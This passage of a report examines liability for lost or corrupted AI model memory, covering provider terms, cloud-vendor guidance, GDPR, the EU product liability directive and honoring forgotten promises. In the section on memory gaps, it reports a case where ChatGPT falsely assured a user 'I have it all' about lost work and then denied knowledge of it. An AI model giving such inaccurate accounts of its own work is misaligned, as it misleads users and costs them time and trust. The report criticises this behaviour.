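The director did what anyone would do with a human colleague. The deployer bears most of the responsibility because it could have saved the rule separately, as described earlier. Some of that responsibility shifts to the provider if the provider runs the compaction and returns a summary the deployer can't read, as OpenAI does. Responsibility also depends on what the assistant told the director. If it replied "I'll always ask first", the director had no reason to repeat the rule. But if it said it could keep the rule only for that conversation and pointed to the settings page for permanent rules, the director could have fixed the problem in a minute and shares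 responsibility for not doing so.

### What providers promise and disclaim

The companies' contracts divide responsibility very differently. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside Europe, give no warranty that content will be "secure or not lost or altered" and exclude damages for lost data. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) offer Claude "as is", and the US version of Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) does the same for Google's services.

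European customers get more protection. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover Switzerland and the UK, commit the company to "reasonable skill and care" and make it responsible for losses that its breach of the terms causes or that were reasonably foreseeable. In the UK version of its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Anthropic accepts responsibility, up to a limit, for foreseeable losses from a breach or from negligence. Both sets of terms leave the customer's statutory rights intact.

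| Terms | Position on lost or faulty service | Most the company will pay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, outside Europe | No warranty; excludes damages for lost data | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI, Europe | Reasonable skill and care | No fixed figure for consumers |
| Anthropic, general version | No warranty; excludes direct and indirect damages | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
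| Anthropic, UK | Responsible for foreseeable loss | Six months' fees or £100, whichever is greater, with exceptions such as injury through negligence |
| Google, US | No warranty; excludes indirect losses | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater |

For someone paying $20 a month, the limit would be $240 with OpenAI or Google and $120 under Anthropic's general terms. Someone using the free versions could get at most $100 from OpenAI or Anthropic and $200 from Google. A user who loses a memory could expect less than these sums, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's exclusions may rule out the claim entirely.

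The charity would have less legal protection than a private user in Europe. If it uses ordinary ChatGPT accounts for its work, an addendum to OpenAI's European terms restores the exclusion of liability for lost data, the $100 liability limit and the jurisdiction of California's courts. Anthropic forbids business use under its UK consumer terms. Both companies have separate contracts for business customers, and the charity should check whether the one it signs covers backup, restoration and notice of changes. It should also check whether the memory feature is still a trial version, because OpenAI's *Service Terms* give no warranty for such versions that content will be "secure or not lost or damaged".

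In its terms, Anthropic also makes users responsible for all actions that Claude takes on their behalf, and tells them not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. Under such terms, the user in the faulty update case would be responsible for letters that resulted from a record the provider had damaged.

Providers have a fair argument for some limit on their liability. They serve a great many people who pay little or nothing, and they can't know whether a note concerns a dinner or a life-threatening allergy. Unlimited liability for lost notes would probably end free memory features. But a $100 limit gives a company little financial reason to pay for recovery, beyond the risk of losing customers.

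OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) told users, "You're in control of ChatGPT's memory". Users can switch memory off, read it and delete from it, which gives them control over their privacy, but they can't restore what an outage has erased. They also can't see everything the assistant used. ChatGPT may list sources beneath a reply, but OpenAI warns that these may not show every factor behind it. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that the label showing when Gemini used saved information is sometimes wrong. It is hard to hold users responsible for checking a memory when the product doesn't reliably show whether that memory was used.

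### What Microsoft and AWS ask of deployers

Guidance from the large cloud companies comes closer to assigning duties according to who controls what. Besides the logging mentioned earlier, Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI systems* asks deployers to label each record with its provenance and keep enough history to roll back. It describes memory as "candidate context, not authoritative truth", so the software should check that a record is relevant and fresh when the assistant retrieves it. Users should be notified when the assistant creates a memory, see how memory influenced a reply, and be able to edit or delete entries.

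Microsoft also suggests measuring the results, such as the share of memory operations logged with full provenance and the average time taken to detect and repair corruption. Most organisations would learn a lot from the second measure. The charity discovered the shellfish error after three days, and only because the colleague happened to see the menu.

AWS asks for a history that software can only add to, and for validation of everything that enters the store. It warns that developers often check what users type but not tool results or the model's own summaries. In the charity's case, the allergy error came from the writer, so a check on the director's messages would have missed it. AWS also warns about monitoring that records memory events but never alerts anyone.

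Both documents are mainly about attackers, and neither mentions changing an embedding model or rebuilding notes with a new writer, so a deployer could follow all of this advice and still leave a migration half finished. The two companies also sell the products they recommend, though a small organisation can do most of the work with a log file and a weekly review.

### Data protection law

Terms of service can't remove duties that the law imposes. The most important law for memory is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data in the EU. The UK has kept a closely related version. The GDPR distinguishes the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, from a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. The charity is the controller for its colleague's allergy record, and the company that hosts its memory store is normally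 a processor.

Four of its requirements bear directly on memory:

- Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay.
- The same article requires protection against accidental loss, destruction or damage.
- Article 32 requires measures appropriate to the risk, including the ability to restore access to data "in a timely manner" after a technical incident, and regular tests of those measures. It sets no number of hours. A quarterly restore drill is a natural way to meet the requirement to test.
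- Article 19 requires the controller to pass corrections on to everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The charity would have to tell the caterer about the peanuts.

An accident can count as a personal data breach even if no outsider sees the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, defines a breach in *Personal data breaches* as a security incident that leads to the accidental or unlawful loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, among other things. The EDPB (2025) calls accidental alteration an integrity breach and accidental loss of access an availability breach, and tells organisations to record every breach in a register. Its full guidelines also count a temporary loss of access as a breach, but not planned maintenance.

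The table applies these definitions to the allergy record. The answers marked "probably" or "unclear" are inferences, because the definition requires a security incident and the guidance wasn't written for assistants' memory.

| What happens to the record | Accuracy problem? | Personal data breach? |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty script changes "peanuts" to "shellfish" | Yes | Yes |
| An outage destroys the record and there is no backup | No | Yes |
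| A fault makes the store unreachable for an afternoon | No | Yes, a temporary one |
| The writer mishears and saves "shellfish" from the start | Yes | Probably not |
| The colleague develops a second allergy and nobody updates the record | Yes | No |
| A half-finished migration hides the record from searches, but staff can still read it | No | Unclear |

A controller must notify the authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to a person is high, the controller must tell that person as well. A changed allergy record could easily create a high risk. A processor has to inform the controller without undue delay, so a hosting company that discovers corrupted personal data can't repair it without telling the controller.

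The GDPR's rule on compensation is close to the principle of control. A controller can escape liability by proving that it was in no way responsible for the damage, and a processor is liable only if it broke its own obligations or acted outside the controller's instructions. However, the GDPR protects personal data rather than the assistant's usefulness, so it covers the record of the allergy but not the grant deadline, even though losing the deadline could cost the charity far more.

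### Product liability from December 2026

A second European law will soon cover some data that isn't personal. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, even if they weren't negligent. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and claimants sue under that national law. No court could have decided a claim under the new rules by early December 2026, so how they apply to an assistant's memory is still untested.

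The directive covers software. According to the IAPP (2024), a professional association for privacy specialists, that includes online services and AI systems, but not free open-source software that developers supply non-commercially. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial, so a free assistant isn't automatically exempt.

The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* lists three kinds of damage that qualify for compensation: death or injury, damage to property, and the "destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes". A private user who loses years of family history from an assistant's memory might have a claim. The charity wouldn't, because it uses its data for work and only natural persons can claim. A colleague who became ill after eating the satay could claim for the injury, even though it happened at work.

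According to recital 20, part of the directive's explanatory introduction, destroyed data doesn't automatically mean a financial loss if the person can get it back for free, for example from a backup or by downloading it again. So if OpenAI restores a blank memory panel after two days, there may be nothing to compensate. A claimant would also struggle to describe a stale record as corrupted, since nothing has changed it.

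The product must also be defective, meaning it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts will look at how the company presented the product. OpenAI tells users that memory doesn't keep every detail, which lowers what they can expect from a summary. That warning would be a weaker defence if a faulty update emptied the whole list of saved memories.

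Makers update their assistants constantly, but one that was already on sale probably comes under the new rules only once an update changes it substantially. Companies can't use their terms of service to exclude or limit liability under the directive, so the $100 limits wouldn't apply to a successful claim.

### What an assistant should say about a gap

Paul Hebert told *Fort Worth Weekly* (*Something Like Human*, 2026) about a time ChatGPT described its own memory wrongly. He was using it to organise files for a legal case. Brinsa's *ChatGPT Lost the Data and Kept the User* recounts that after three hours of work, Hebert received a chart with three rows. He asked for the rest, and ChatGPT told him "I have it all" and offered to move the data to a new conversation. When he asked where the data was, it replied that it didn't know what he was talking about.

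By the fourth such loss, Hebert had started to blame himself. He later called for an ambulance during a panic attack, though Brinsa is careful not to say what caused his distress. Hebert sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court in May 2026, without a lawyer. His claims are allegations, and OpenAI didn't respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

Brinsa's explanation of why such an answer does harm is that starting over could take hours, while asking again takes seconds. A rough calculation supports this. If redoing the work takes 180 minutes and another question takes one, asking again is worthwhile as long as the chance of recovering the work is above

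1 / 180 ≈ 0.6%

When an assistant insists it has everything, the user keeps greatly overestimating the chance that another search will work, however many have failed. Hebert could have stopped after the first attempt if the assistant had honestly said, "I can't find it."

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how each company's models should behave, both call for honesty and openness about uncertainty. For memory, this means distinguishing between finding no record, being unable to look, and knowing that something never happened. An assistant can almost never know from its memory store alone that something never happened.

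| Situation | A good reply from the charity's assistant |
|---|---|
| The search worked and found nothing | "I've searched my saved records and found no promise to send a report. I may have made one that wasn't saved." |
| The search failed | "I can't open my saved records at the moment, so I don't know whether I promised this." |
| The record is old and the action matters | "My note from 12 January says to ask you before writing to donors. Is that still right?" |
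| The user asks for lost work | "I can see three rows of the chart. I can't find the others, so please don't rely on me having them." |

Brinsa argues that by the second failed attempt the user should see what the system checked and have a way to verify what is left. The deployer has to support this, because an assistant can report a failed search only if the software signals the failure. The software could also pass on the record counts described earlier, so that the assistant can distinguish an emptied store from a new user's.

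People would soon ignore a warning that came with every reply, just as they approve frequent requests out of habit. The assistant should mention a gap in its memory only when it affects what the user is about to do.

An assistant also shouldn't make up a plausible explanation for a missing record. When a user asks why it forgot something, the assistant usually can't access the logs needed to find the cause. It is enough to say "I don't know why the record is missing," and the user can then ask someone who has the logs.

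### When a user shows a promise the assistant can't find

Suppose a donor forwards an email in which the charity's assistant promised to spend her gift only on school meals. Staff restored a backup last month, and the assistant has no record of the promise. It should neither deny having made it nor pretend to remember. It can proceed like this:

1. Look for other copies in the sent mail, the raw history and the scheduler.
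2. Follow any restriction in the promise straight away. Setting the gift aside for a few days does little harm, and spending it on something else may be impossible to undo.
3. Pass anything that involves money, a new permission or a legal obligation to a person with the authority to decide.
4. Save a new record that gives the donor's email as its source and today as the date of recovery. Copying the old date without a note would make the record look as though it had been there all along.
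5. Alert the staff who look after the memory store, because other promises from the same period may be missing too.

There is a strong case that the charity should keep the promise even if the assistant has forgotten it. The donor relied on the email and couldn't see the memory store, while the charity chose to let an assistant write to her and could have kept better records. If forgetting a promise released a business from it, businesses could reduce their obligations by keeping worse backups.

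Courts may be unsympathetic to a business that blames its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case concerned wrong advice rather than a forgotten promise, and it doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but the passenger, too, had kept a record of what the chatbot told him.

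A business also has good reasons to refuse to honor some of an assistant's promises. The assistant may have had no authority to make the promise, and the user may have had reason to know that. The promise may be impossible to keep, for example because it is beyond the assistant's abilities, or keeping it may be unfair to someone else. The user's copy of the conversation may also lack the message in which the assistant corrected itself.

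These objections justify exceptions more than a general right to refuse. The charity should keep the promise about school meals, because that is an ordinary condition for a donor to attach to a gift. If the assistant had promised to name a building after her, the director could reasonably decline, apologise and offer to return the money. If the two sides disagree about what the assistant said and the charity has lost the log, the donor should normally get the benefit of the doubt, because the charity was responsible for keeping the log.

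### Should users keep their own backups?

Providers' terms in effect leave users to protect themselves. This has some merit, because a user knows which records matter most and can copy ten of them into a document in a few minutes. Copies outside the service also survive failures that the provider can't repair. Brinsa notes that OpenAI can't restore a deleted chat, even through its support staff.

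However, people use an assistant's memory so that they don't have to keep notes themselves. They also can't copy what they can't see, and a summary may omit details that the assistant still uses. Automatic backups may break the provider's rules, since OpenAI forbids users to extract data "automatically or programmatically". A user who wants a nightly copy is therefore limited to the export tools the company provides. Google offers one called Takeout, and promises users a chance to export their content if it stops offering a service or makes a change that seriously harms their use of it.

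The effort involved also favours the provider. If a user spends ten minutes a month copying records, that comes to two hours a year. If re-entering 200 lost records takes ten hours, as estimated earlier, the copying pays for itself only when the chance of losing everything in a given year exceeds

2 / 10 = 20%

A service that often lost its users' stored memories wouldn't keep many users. A provider can protect every account with one automatic backup, at very little cost per account.

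Losing a few of the records would do serious harm, so the charity should also keep allergies, payment details and promises to donors in its own files. Nobody should rely on an assistant as the only written record of a life-threatening allergy. These files contain personal data, so the charity has to correct and delete entries there too.

Beyond that short list, a user who loses memories in an outage shouldn't be told that they should have made a copy. The directive leaves room for that argument, because it lets courts reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault. National courts will have to decide whether a private person without a backup is at fault.
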